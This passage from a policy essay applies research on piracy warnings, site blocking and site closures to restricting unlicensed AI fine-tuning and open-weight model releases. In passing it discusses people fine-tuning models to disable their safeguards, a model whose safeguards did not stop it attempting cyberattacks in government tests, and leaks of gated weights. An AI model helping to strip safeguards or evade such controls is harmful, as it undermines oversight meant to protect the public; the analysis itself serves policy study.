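The close match proves little, however, because 12% is the chance that the agency acts on one report, and a file-sharer may generate many. The man in Belfort had generated almost 150. If someone generates five reports within six months, the chance that the agency acts on at least one is

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%.

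On that assumption, the agency should have sent about 750,000 second warnings. It sent far fewer, which would suggest that many people had stopped or moved elsewhere. But this estimate depends almost entirely on how many reports a typical person generates, which the agency didn't publish.

Giblin found no convincing evidence that any of the systems had reduced infringement, and little that they had increased legal sales. The Institute for Policy Innovation, an American free-market think tank, accused her of bias. Much of its reply concerns her acquaintances and her earlier criticism of the New Zealand law, which have no bearing on whether her analysis is correct. It argues more persuasively that she finds a reason to discount every favourable figure. She does sometimes hold evidence to different standards. She reasonably rejects industry figures that come without a method, but cites comments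 on internet forums as evidence that New Zealanders were getting round the law.

She also goes further than her evidence when she concludes that the systems are not effective at reducing infringement. Her review shows that their supporters had not proved an effect, but there may have been one. Still, governments had spent years and tens of millions of euros on these systems and could have collected much better data.

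The Lescure Report, a 2013 French government review, concluded that the law had perhaps reduced peer-to-peer piracy, but that people had mostly moved to other illegal sources rather than legal ones. Most of this evidence fits that conclusion, as does the later shift to streaming. After a decade, Hadopi's president claimed that the agency had helped to reverse the growth of piracy, but acknowledged that more than ten million people a month still used illegal services.

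### Why a first warning may not deter anyone

Arnold and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a warning system might do little to stop people from starting to share files. They simplify the French procedure to a warning at the first detection and a fine at the second, after which the person stops sharing.

Let g be what someone gains each month by sharing files instead of using other sources, p the chance of detection in a month as that person sees it, and F the fine. After a warning, the next detection will bring the fine, so the person continues only if

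g > pF.

Under Becker's rule, a person who gains €10 a month and faces a €1,500 fine will stop if the monthly chance of detection is above 0.67%.

Before the first warning, detection costs nothing except the end of the period in which file-sharing is free of risk. For someone who plans to stop once warned, the total value of starting is

g ÷ (r + p),

where r is the rate at which the person discounts the future. With a discount rate of 1% a month and a 5% chance of detection, this is €10 ÷ 0.06, or about €167. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, the value falls to about €20, but it is still positive. Anyone who gains from file-sharing will therefore start, whatever they think the risk is.

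The perceived risk should still affect how much people share. Someone who shares more attracts a warning sooner, so a person who fears detection has a reason to share less. The model also implies that if legal services improve, people who haven't yet received a warning will share more, because losing access to file-sharing matters less.

This reasoning assumes that a warning does no harm by itself, but Nagin's work on arrest suggests that it can. A registered letter, for example, may embarrass a teenager whose parents open it. If someone who gains €10 a month from piracy would pay €100 to avoid a warning, they would not start when the monthly chance of detection was above 10%. Warnings can therefore deter beginners, but only those who dislike the warning itself.

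### The French survey

Arnold and colleagues tested the model with a May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users. Of these, 22% shared files through peer-to-peer networks, which the agency monitored, and 30% downloaded illegally from sources it didn't monitor. Only 3.6% had received a warning.

On average, respondents estimated a 36% chance that an illegal downloader would be caught, which is above the 30% at which Paternoster suggested people begin to take a risk seriously. Most respondents also overestimated what the agency could see, and 68% wrongly believed it monitored direct downloads.

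In a simple comparison, people who thought detection was ten percentage points more likely were one percentage point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. But experience of file-sharing can also change what people believe about the risk. The study therefore used the mistaken belief that the agency monitored people who swapped files on USB sticks and hard drives, on the assumption that this belief affected file-sharing only by changing the perceived risk.

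With this adjustment, perceived risk no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether people shared files or how often. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the law had no substantial deterrent effect, but their results are less decisive than that. The adjusted estimate was larger than the simple one, a fall of about five points for every ten-point rise in perceived risk, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of one. The survey is compatible with both the model's prediction and a useful amount of deterrence.

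The evidence of displacement is similarly limited. Across the full sample, using unmonitored sources was not clearly related to using peer-to-peer networks. Among the 41% who had many friends or relatives who pirated, people who used unmonitored sources were less likely to use the monitored ones. These respondents also put the risk of detection about ten points lower than others did. Friends can explain which methods the agency watches, so the best-informed pirates may have switched to unmonitored sources while others remained confused. But a single survey can't show people changing their habits over time.

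Arnold and colleagues reconcile their findings with the rise in iTunes sales by suggesting that people learned about legal services from publicity about the law. This would also explain why sales rose before any warnings went out.

### When more detection can increase piracy

*Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy*, which presents a later version of the model, finds that a higher chance of detection can increase piracy and that a heavier punishment is the only policy certain to reduce it.

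The equations in the 2014 version suggest how this could happen. Suppose a month without a warning is worth €10 to someone, and downloading one more film a month raises their monthly chance of a warning from 4% to 5%. The remaining warning-free period is then worth €10 ÷ 0.05, or €200, and the extra film puts 1% of that, or €2, at risk. Now suppose the agency monitors everyone more closely, so the extra film raises the chance from 19% to 20%. The warning-free period is then worth only €10 ÷ 0.20, or €50, and the expected loss from the extra film falls to 50 cents. Because the person has less to lose, they download more before the warning arrives.

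Extra monitoring has this effect when it raises the risk for light and heavy users by the same amount. In the 2014 version, greater perceived risk also made each additional download more dangerous, which was enough to reduce file-sharing. A heavier fine doesn't have this drawback because it makes the period after a warning less attractive, which gives people more reason to avoid getting a warning for longer.

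This seems to contradict the finding that certainty deters more than severity, but that finding comes from arrests and short jail terms. Under a three-strikes system, the first detections bring only letters, so raising the chance of detection makes a letter more certain, while punishment may remain very unlikely.

The model's argument for severe penalties also assumes that people plan several stages ahead. The evidence on sentencing suggests that many offenders don't. A French file-sharer whose expected fine was a few cents would hardly have noticed if the fine had doubled.

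### What a warning system for fine-tuning would need

A warning system for unlicensed fine-tuning would need to detect violations regularly. Because training at home is so hard to observe, most warnings would go to people who published a model or rented a cloud company's chips.

The smaller number of offenders would help. Suppose that 20,000 people a year published models that broke the rule. An agency that sent as many cases to prosecutors as Hadopi did in 2018 could prosecute

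1,031 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 5%

of them. It would have to staff the last stage properly from the start, because Sweden's experience suggests that people may need only about six months to notice that nothing happens. It would also need permission to check people it had already warned more often than others. In Europe, the court rulings of 2024 and 2026 would make repeated matching of people with their models harder.

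The first detection should carry some penalty, so that people can't count on a first offence going unpunished. A small fixed penalty within days would resemble HOPE more than Hadopi. The agency would have to identify people accurately, because a mistaken fine is harder to apologise for than a mistaken warning. A licence that is quick and cheap to get would give people who received a warning a legal alternative, as Spotify did in Sweden.

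Some people would respond to enforcement by keeping their models private. Copyright holders gain nothing when a pirate moves to another source, because he still gets the film. A regulator may partly succeed if someone stops publishing a model, since other people can no longer download it. But the regulator would also no longer see what that person was doing.

The agency could test whether the warnings worked by choosing at random which first-time offenders to warn immediately and which to warn six months later. If those already warned were detected again less often than those still waiting, the difference would be the effect of the warning on detectable offences. France could have settled much of the dispute over its repeat-offence figures this way. The agency would still need surveys to find out how many people had merely become harder to detect.

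Even a well-designed three-strikes system would suit only violations that a government can tolerate more than once, such as, perhaps, a hobbyist forgetting to get a licence. It would not suit fine-tuning a model to help with a serious attack, because the attack could take place before the second warning.

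## Blocking and closing pirate sites

Enforcers turned from users to the sites that supplied them, and economists have studied about a dozen of the resulting blocks and closures. Some achieved very little, while others moved a noticeable number of people to legal services.

### What each measure removes

A block affects only customers of the internet providers ordered to carry it out. Governments like blocking because they can order it at home even when the site is abroad.

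Closing a link site affects all its users, but a rival can build a similar list of links fairly cheaply because the films are still on other companies' servers. Kino.to, a German-language link site that police closed in 2011, had at least 1.3 million links. A court traced only about 13,000 of them to storage services that the site's owners also ran.

Closing a cyberlocker does more damage because every link to its files stops working, including links on sites the police took no action against, and someone has to upload the films again.

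### Britain's three waves of blocking

Danaher and colleagues studied three waves of site blocking in Britain. The country's six main internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in the spring of 2012, 19 video sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. A market research firm supplied browsing records for the three months before and the three months after each wave, from people who had let it track them. The study compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users.

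After The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, many users went elsewhere. The heaviest users' visits to the site fell from an average of 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites, which list files shared over BitTorrent, rose from 80 to 103. The lightest users' visits to those other sites fell. Heavy users also turned to VPNs more often. Visits to paid streaming services may have risen for a month, but the increase did not last.

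This displacement appears only partial in the raw counts. The heaviest users made about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and only 22 more to other torrent sites. But they may have downloaded nearly as much as before, since one visit can lead to many downloads and the firm may have missed some copies of the blocked site.

Blocking 19 sites in 2013, by contrast, increased visits to paid services by about 8% among people who had used those sites. They also made fewer visits to unblocked cyberlockers, but not to other torrent sites, and VPN use rose again. The estimates for 2012 and 2013 are less certain because the firm would release only averages for ten groups of users. On a stricter statistical test, a rise in paid visits as large as the one in 2013 would appear about 8% of the time if the blocks had no effect.

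For 2014 the researchers had individual records from 24,620 people, whose visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%. For each monthly visit that someone had made to those sites before the block, their use of paid services rose by an extra 1.04%. Someone who used to visit six or seven times a month would therefore have increased their use of paid services by roughly

6.5 × 1.04% ≈ 7%.

That is also the study's overall estimate for people affected by the block. The estimate rose to 12% when the researchers included only people the firm had tracked for all seven months, and they treat the two figures as a range. Visits to unblocked pirate sites also fell. These visits had already been falling slightly faster among heavy users before the block, so Danaher and colleagues don't say how much of the drop the block caused.

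The gain in paid viewing was small in absolute terms. People affected by the 2014 block averaged 2.37 visits a month to paid services afterwards, so a rise of 7% to 12% amounts to about one extra visit every four to six months. Some of the gain came from new customers, as people who had used the blocked sites but no paid service became 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start using one.

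In the raw averages for 2014, visits to paid services rose from 1.0 to 3.2 a month among the 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites. Among the 1,650 people in the two next-heaviest groups, visits grew more slowly than among people who had hardly used the blocked sites. A small number of very heavy pirates may therefore account for much of the estimated effect, though these averages aren't a fair test by themselves because people joined and left the panel.

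### Why blocking more sites might work better

Danaher and colleagues think the main reason is that finding a new pirate site takes effort. A user has to search for one, learn how it works and find out whether its files contain malware. Someone who already knows another good site avoids most of this effort.

Suppose a person knows three pirate sites. Blocking one of them leaves two. If providers block 80% of popular sites, and the person's three are a random selection, the chance that all three are blocked is

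0.8³ ≈ 51%.

The person must then decide whether to look for another site or pay. If a streaming subscription with the same films costs £7 a month and the person values their free time at £5 an hour, paying becomes the better choice once piracy takes more than

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 hours

of extra searching a month. Blocking doesn't have to make piracy impossible to have this effect, but there has to be a subscription worth buying.

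A large wave of blocks might also frighten people by suggesting that the authorities have become stricter. Danaher and colleagues consider this explanation less likely because fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site in 2013, but only visits to cyberlockers fell. Several of the blocked sites were link sites that led people to cyberlockers, so making films harder to find would produce the same pattern. However, heavy users' visits to other torrent sites had been rising before the blocks, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without the blocks.

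A randomised experiment by Sivan, Smith and Telang provides better evidence for the role of search. When a search engine moved pirate links for films lower in its results, people watched more films legally, even though nobody had threatened them or blocked a site.

Legal services could also explain why the later waves of blocking worked better than the 2012 block. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before providers blocked The Pirate Bay. By late 2013 many more people knew of a convenient legal service, so blocking a single site might have worked better by then too. The British data can't separate the effect of blocking more sites from the effect of better legal services.

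### Blocks in other countries

Dutch providers also blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012. *Baywatch* (Poort, Leenheer and colleagues, 2014) found no effect on the share of Dutch people who downloaded from illegal sources, although a small group said they had cut down or stopped.

TahawulTech gives the survey figures behind this result. Among customers of four providers, the share who had recently used illegal sources rose from 15.7% just before the block to 18.4% six months after it. Among customers of two other providers, which had started blocking three months earlier, the share rose from 22.5% to 25.2% between the same two surveys. Both shares rose by 2.7 percentage points, so introducing the block made no visible difference. According to TorrentFreak (2014), a Dutch court relied on these findings when it lifted the block.

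Larger waves of blocking have produced results closer to the later British ones. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a 2024 paper by Danaher, Sivan, Smith and Telang on India and Brazil. Visits to legal video sites rose by 8.1% after Indian providers blocked 380 sites in December 2019 and by 3.1% after they blocked another 173 in September 2020. Visits to paid streaming sites rose by 5.2% after Brazilian providers blocked 174 sites in July 2021. Visits to unblocked pirate sites also rose in Brazil but did not rise significantly in India.

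Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2024), in *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks*, found that piracy fell after sites were blocked but the use of paid services didn't rise significantly. They worked with a telecoms company in a country where providers block batches of sites without involving a court. TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, infers that the country was Portugal and reports a sample of 100,000 subscribers. Internet traffic fell among households that had used BitTorrent and didn't noticeably recover. Uploads fell more than downloads, so some households may have moved to pirate streaming, which doesn't require uploading. Searches for ways around the blocks rose sharply at first. Legal streaming was still poorly developed in that country, which may be why people who gave up BitTorrent didn't start paying for films.

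### Closing sites

In January 2012, the US Justice Department closed Megaupload, one of the world's largest cyberlockers, which held 25 petabytes of files. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries where the site's popularity had varied. Nearly 17% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site in December 2011, compared with under 2% of Americans. After the closure, sales and rentals rose more in countries where more people had used Megaupload. Danaher and Smith estimate that digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been.

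Part of this gain may have come from how other cyberlockers reacted. Within days, two competitors, Filesonic and Fileserve, stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded. Closing one company had frightened these two into leaving the business, which rarely happens when a government only blocks a website.

*Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found that after the closure, cinema takings rose for large films but fell for small independent ones. Small films may have depended more on pirates recommending them to friends.

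The closure of Kino.to was much less successful. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) analysed a year of browsing by 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain. Kino.to had received 79% of visits to pirate streaming sites in Germany, but after it closed, its users' visits to such sites fell by only 27%, and visits in Germany as a whole fell by 4.5%. Piracy began to recover after about five weeks, and cinemas, DVDs and legal online services did not clearly gain.

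The German data support the idea that the effort of finding another site matters. After Kino.to closed, people who had already used other pirate sites moved to them more readily than people who had used only Kino.to. Those who had used only Kino.to visited cinema websites 2.6% more often after the closure, but they did not use other legal options more.

News coverage also introduced some people to piracy. Germans who had never used Kino.to but read about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%, mainly after reading articles that named alternatives or said viewers faced no legal risk. The sample included only 100 such readers, and people who click on an article about piracy may already be interested in trying it. Still, this is a reason to be cautious about publicising enforcement. People who read that an agency has suppressed a particular AI model could learn that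 the model exists and decide that it is worth finding.

The closure left enforcers with more sites to target. Over the next six months, two sites each received about a third of the visits, and 17 smaller ones shared the rest.

A similar closure in Brazil had a better result. MegafilmesHD was the country's most popular pirate site, with about 60 million visits a month and 150,000 links, mostly to films in Portuguese or with Portuguese subtitles. Police raided it in November 2015. In *From Bootleg to Binge*, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) followed 2,557 internet users for three months on either side of the raid, using the same method as the British study. Users of MegafilmesHD increased their visits to other streaming pirate sites by 20% and their time there by 61%. But they also visited Netflix 6% more often and spent 11% more time on it.

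Total pirate viewing probably fell as well. Before the raid, the average person in the sample spent about 57 minutes a month on MegafilmesHD and 28 on similar sites. Afterwards, the averages were 1 minute and 49 minutes, so the total fell by 40%, from roughly 84 minutes to 50. This comparison does not adjust for other changes over those months.

In the Brazilian study, women moved to other pirate sites less than men did. Professionals found new pirate sites more readily than other people, perhaps because they were better at searching. Unemployed people were less likely to move to other pirate sites, but their time on Netflix also rose less, presumably because they couldn't afford it. The researchers tested many groups and some were small, so a few of these differences may be due to chance.

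The table summarises the results.

| Action | Pirate use afterwards | Legal use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kino.to closed, Germany, 2011 | Down 27% among its users and 4.5% overall | No clear gain |
| Megaupload closed, 2012 | Not measured | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% |
| The Pirate Bay blocked, Netherlands, 2012 | Share of people pirating did not fall | No gain found |
| The Pirate Bay blocked, Britain, 2012 | Up at other torrent sites | No lasting gain |
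| 19 sites blocked, Britain, 2013 | Down at cyberlockers, not at torrent sites | Paid streaming visits up 8% |
| 53 sites blocked, Britain, 2014 | Down, including at unblocked sites | Paid streaming visits up 7–12% |
| MegafilmesHD closed, Brazil, 2015 | Up 20% at other streaming pirate sites | Netflix visits up 6% |
| 380 and then 173 sites blocked, India, 2019–2020 | No significant rise at unblocked sites | Up 8.1%, then 3.1% |
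| 174 sites blocked, Brazil, 2021 | Up at unblocked sites | Up 5.2% |
| Batches of sites blocked, probably Portugal | BitTorrent households' traffic down | No significant gain in paid services |

A film company cares mostly about the last column, because a pirate who stops watching films brings in no money. A government trying to restrict AI training would care more about the middle column. It would count the Portuguese result as a success, because people pirated less.

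### How long the effects last and who funded the research

Most of these studies cover only about three months after the action. Danaher told TorrentFreak that he would like to study longer periods, but that the number of people a research firm can track continuously shrinks quickly as the period grows. An Italian study of more than two dozen blocked sites found that piracy later recovered, as it did after the closure of Kino.to. The gains in legal viewing could therefore be temporary, or they could last if people keep their new subscriptions, as Swedes seem to have kept using Spotify.

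The film industry has an interest in the results and has helped pay for several of the studies. The research on Britain, India and MegafilmesHD comes from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The Motion Picture Association has given the centre several million dollars since 2012, recently about $1 million a year. Three film studios supplied the sales figures for the Megaupload study. The researchers say they work independently, and Danaher says the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds with the studios' data.

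The centre's researchers published the unfavourable result for The Pirate Bay, but every estimated rise in legal streaming in the table also comes from them. Studies of Kino.to and the Dutch block by other researchers found no gain. Funding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Peukert and his colleagues found that large films benefited from Megaupload's closure. Imke Reimers found that book sales rose by 15% after a private company had pirated copies removed from websites and search results. An independent team should repeat the British analysis over a longer period before a government relies on the size of the estimates.

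### Blocking the wrong sites

Blocks can also cut people off from sites that have nothing to do with piracy. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) explains that the risk depends on the method. If an internet provider blocks traffic to an IP address, it may also block thousands of unrelated sites that share the address. Sharing addresses is especially common on content delivery networks, which keep copies of customers' websites on servers around the world so that pages load faster. The blocked address may also serve a different site a few minutes later.

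Refusing to look up a site's name is more precise, but customers can use another lookup service, and encryption increasingly hides lookups from the provider. Inspecting the traffic itself is more precise still, but it is expensive and intrusive, and it doesn't work on encrypted content.

Mistakes are more likely when blocking has to be fast. Traditionally, a court approved a fixed list of sites, which pirates could avoid by moving to a new address. Many courts now let copyright holders add new addresses without asking again. For live sport, internet providers may have to block an address within minutes. Italy's Piracy Shield system gives them 30 minutes, so no judge can check each address first.

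Antonio Prado documents some of the consequences of blocking in Italy. Blocking a single IP address sometimes took down whole groups of legitimate services. Blocks also affected servers that handle email or look up website names, and networks that protect sites from attack. The blocklist once included a Google address connected with Piracy Shield's own blocking page.

In Spain, the football league La Liga and the telecoms company Telefónica obtained a court order that requires internet providers to block pirated streams during matches. Some of the blocked addresses belong to Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, so the blocks have also made unrelated websites unreachable.

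The United States has been slower to adopt site blocking. Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2025, the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act and the Block BEARD Act, that would let copyright holders ask a federal court to order blocks of foreign pirate sites.

Marcus and colleagues attribute much of the wrongful blocking in Europe to poor incentives. Copyright holders request the blocks, but internet companies pay to carry them out and other people suffer from the mistakes. The report recommends that copyright holders contribute to the cost and compensate anyone harmed by an excessive block, and that governments stop blocking by IP address. Nord Security, a VPN company, commissioned the report, and some recent blocking orders apply to VPN companies. The technical explanation of shared addresses doesn't depend on the sponsor's interests, but the report's generally negative assessment of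 blocking may deserve some scepticism.

Football is an unusual case because a match loses most of its value when it ends, so a two-hour block can be worth having. Such a block would achieve little against an AI model, which people could download the next day and keep.

### How much depends on legal alternatives

The actions that increased legal viewing all took place where people had a reasonable legal service to switch to. When police closed Kino.to in 2011, Germans couldn't yet subscribe to Netflix or anything like it. When police closed MegafilmesHD in 2015, Netflix was well established in Brazil, with over 70% of the subscription video market. Both sites were dominant link sites, and the films stayed online after each closure, but only the MegafilmesHD closure measurably increased legal viewing.

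Danaher, Hersh and Smith instead suggest that the sites' popularity made the difference, since 40% of their Brazilian sample had used MegafilmesHD and only 17% of the German sample had used Kino.to. Both explanations fit these two cases, but of the two, only legal alternatives help to explain the British results and the lack of a gain in the Portuguese study.

More direct evidence comes from a case in which a company withdrew a legal option. In December 2007 the American television network NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store after a dispute. Danaher and three colleagues found in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010) that piracy of NBC's programmes then rose by about 11% compared with programmes still on sale. When NBC returned to iTunes nine months later, piracy fell by less, and the fall could have been due to chance. Some people who had started to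 pirate may have seen no reason to stop.

Film piracy in the EU has declined as streaming services have spread. Marcus and colleagues report that the average internet user's monthly visits to pirate sources of on-demand films fell by about 65%, from 2.6 in January 2017 to 0.9 at the end of 2023. They attribute the decline to lower prices and better availability. Blocking also became more common over those years, so the trend alone can't show how much each contributed.

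Piracy is still widespread. Internet users visit pirate sites more than ten times a month on average, counting all kinds of content. In a 2023 survey of over 25,000 Europeans, 14% admitted to deliberately using illegal sources, as did 33% of those aged 15 to 24. Among people who used illegal sources, 43% said that lower prices might make them stop. Among those who didn't, 44% said the main reason was that they could get what they wanted legally. Respondents may have chosen answers that made them look good, but their answers are consistent with the evidence from NBC.

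Legal services can also become less attractive. Sports leagues often divide the rights to their matches among several broadcasters, so a fan may need several subscriptions to follow one team. Marcus and colleagues mention the owner of a Spanish second-division club who complained that he had to pay several companies to watch all his own team's matches, and often couldn't watch them at all from abroad.

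### What could replace unlicensed training

A legal film service offers pirates the same film they would otherwise copy. Whether a legal alternative could similarly replace unlicensed AI training depends on what the rule forbids.

If the rule only required a licence, the simplest alternative would be a licence that people could get online in a few minutes. Another would be a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer sends in data, the company trains a copy of a model on its own computers, and the customer uses the finished model over the internet. The company keeps the weights, so it can test what the model does and withdraw it if necessary. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for an H100, the 3.4-hour job described earlier would cost about $10.

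Many hobbyists might find this easier than doing the work themselves, but they would have to send the company their data, some of which may be private. They couldn't use the model without an internet connection, and the company could change it or take it away. People who already own a suitable graphics card can fine-tune a small model for little more than the cost of electricity. The Brazilian results suggest that people with little money would be the hardest to attract, so the service might need a free tier.

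A legal alternative is much harder to provide if the rule forbids a purpose, such as disabling a model's safeguards, because no licensed company could openly offer that without defeating the rule. A company could still satisfy some of the people who now disable safeguards. Someone who does so because a model keeps refusing harmless requests might be content with a model that refuses less often, and a safety researcher might accept supervised access to a modified model. Neither option would satisfy someone who wants help with an attack.

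Even so, drawing away the harmless users could make enforcement easier. Suppose that 10,000 people fine-tune models without a licence and 100 of them have a dangerous purpose. An investigator who picks a case at random has a 1% chance of finding one of the 100. If legal services attract 80% of the harmless users, 1,980 of those remain, and the chance rises to

100 ÷ (1,980 + 100) ≈ 4.8%.

The agency would still have to find 100 people among 2,080, but it would waste far less effort on people who only wanted to adapt a model to their own documents.

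Making models harder to find would probably help less than it did with films. A pirate has to find a working source for every new film, so blocking keeps inconveniencing them. Someone who wants to fine-tune a model needs to download it only once, and blocking the source afterwards doesn't affect their copy. The legal service would therefore have to be available before the restrictions took effect, while people were still choosing how to train their models.

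## Restricting fine-tuning through the supply of downloadable models

Home fine-tuning relies on pre-training that costs far more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model the same size as the one in the 3.4-hour example, on about 15 trillion tokens. The example used 100 million. By the 6ND formula, Meta needed

(1.5 × 10¹³) ÷ 10⁸ = 150,000

times as much computation. At the same speed and the same assumed price of $3 an hour, the pre-training would keep one H100 busy for 58 years and cost about $1.5 million, compared with $10 for the fine-tuning.

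Hardly any hobbyists could train their own base model if there were none to download. A government that can't see what people do on their own computers might therefore do better to control the release of model weights, since it would be dealing with a few large, known companies.

### Who supplies the models

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of 18 key open-weight releases from eight companies since February 2023. The four from 2026 all came from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu. The timeline is one researcher's selection, and Amazon has since published a model called Ergo, but the number of suppliers is clearly small.

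The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, the gap was 71 days.

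By this measure the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Other estimates are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for hacking and related skills. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

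People at home are much further behind than this, because the best open-weight models are too big for them. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean site for AI programmers, the new model starts from Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion weights. Even if each weight took up only four bits, or half a byte, the file would come to

2.78 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes ≈ 1.4 terabytes.

The weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Someone with a gaming card has to work with a model hundreds of times smaller, so the three-month gap applies to models that a company or a well-funded group can adapt.

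Many of those companies use the models for harmless purposes. A November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives examined how American firms use Chinese models. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the case of Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises support cases. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

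Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba has no Airbnb account to close. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They consider the resulting copies far harder to trace than the Huawei equipment that American phone companies later had to remove.

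### Deciding not to release a model

The most effective control is for the developer to keep the weights and sell only access to the model.

How much this achieves depends on how soon another developer releases a similar model. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The House committees describe Mythos Preview as an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The company that reported this competes with Zhipu and is not neutral, but the five-month gap is close to Barry's estimate. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone could download a comparable model.

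A government could also intervene between the launch of a model and the release of its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Government testers in Britain and the United States used those 11 days for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never gained full control in these tasks, whereas the most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 of them on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had no power to prevent Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing the weights.

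A test of the model as it stands can also underestimate how capable people will later make it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, the October model, as K3 with much more computation spent on the later stages of training. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot is a large company with a lot of hardware, but after July anyone with similar resources could have started from K3's weights.

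OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. It was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. This is a sensible test for an irreversible decision, but OpenAI wanted to release the model and also decided how much effort to put into the test.

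Governments have so far been reluctant to forbid the publication of downloadable models. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want an American programme to produce open-weight models, which would add to the supply.

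China may go further. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the strongest models are among the targets. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them over the internet, and it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. Models already published would therefore stay available, but a developer might not publish the weights of a future model at all, since it can't put them on the open internet for Chinese users only.

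If China alone stopped publishing, American companies could still supply new models, and Ergo is only 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A halt by every developer would have a much larger effect. If nobody had published another model after 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best one available, and a year later it would be

93 + 365 = 458 days

behind. Decentralised training would not quickly fill the gap, since Covenant-72B, trained in 2026, only roughly matched a Meta model from 2023. The cost would fall on users such as Airbnb, and on people with no good substitute. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

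### Giving the weights only to approved people

A developer can require people to apply, give their names and accept conditions before they download a model's weights. Meta did this in February 2023, when it offered its first LLaMA model to researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies kept circulating, and in July Meta made the next version available to almost anyone.

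A single leak is enough, so the number of recipients matters a great deal. Suppose that each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%,

but with 1,000 it is 63%. A gate may be adequate for a few laboratories that sign contracts and receive individually marked copies. Where anyone can pass by ticking a box, it mostly produces a list of names, many of which may be false.

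### Removing models from hosting sites

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, above all Hugging Face, a file-hosting site for developers. Like cyberlockers, these sites store the files themselves, so they can remove a model within minutes.

Removing a model from a website has not usually made it unavailable. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, included images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In August 2024 the start-up Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face without giving a public reason. Other people had copies, and an exact copy was soon available on Hugging Face.

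When a website bans a large group of models, users can move them to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from its payment processors. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

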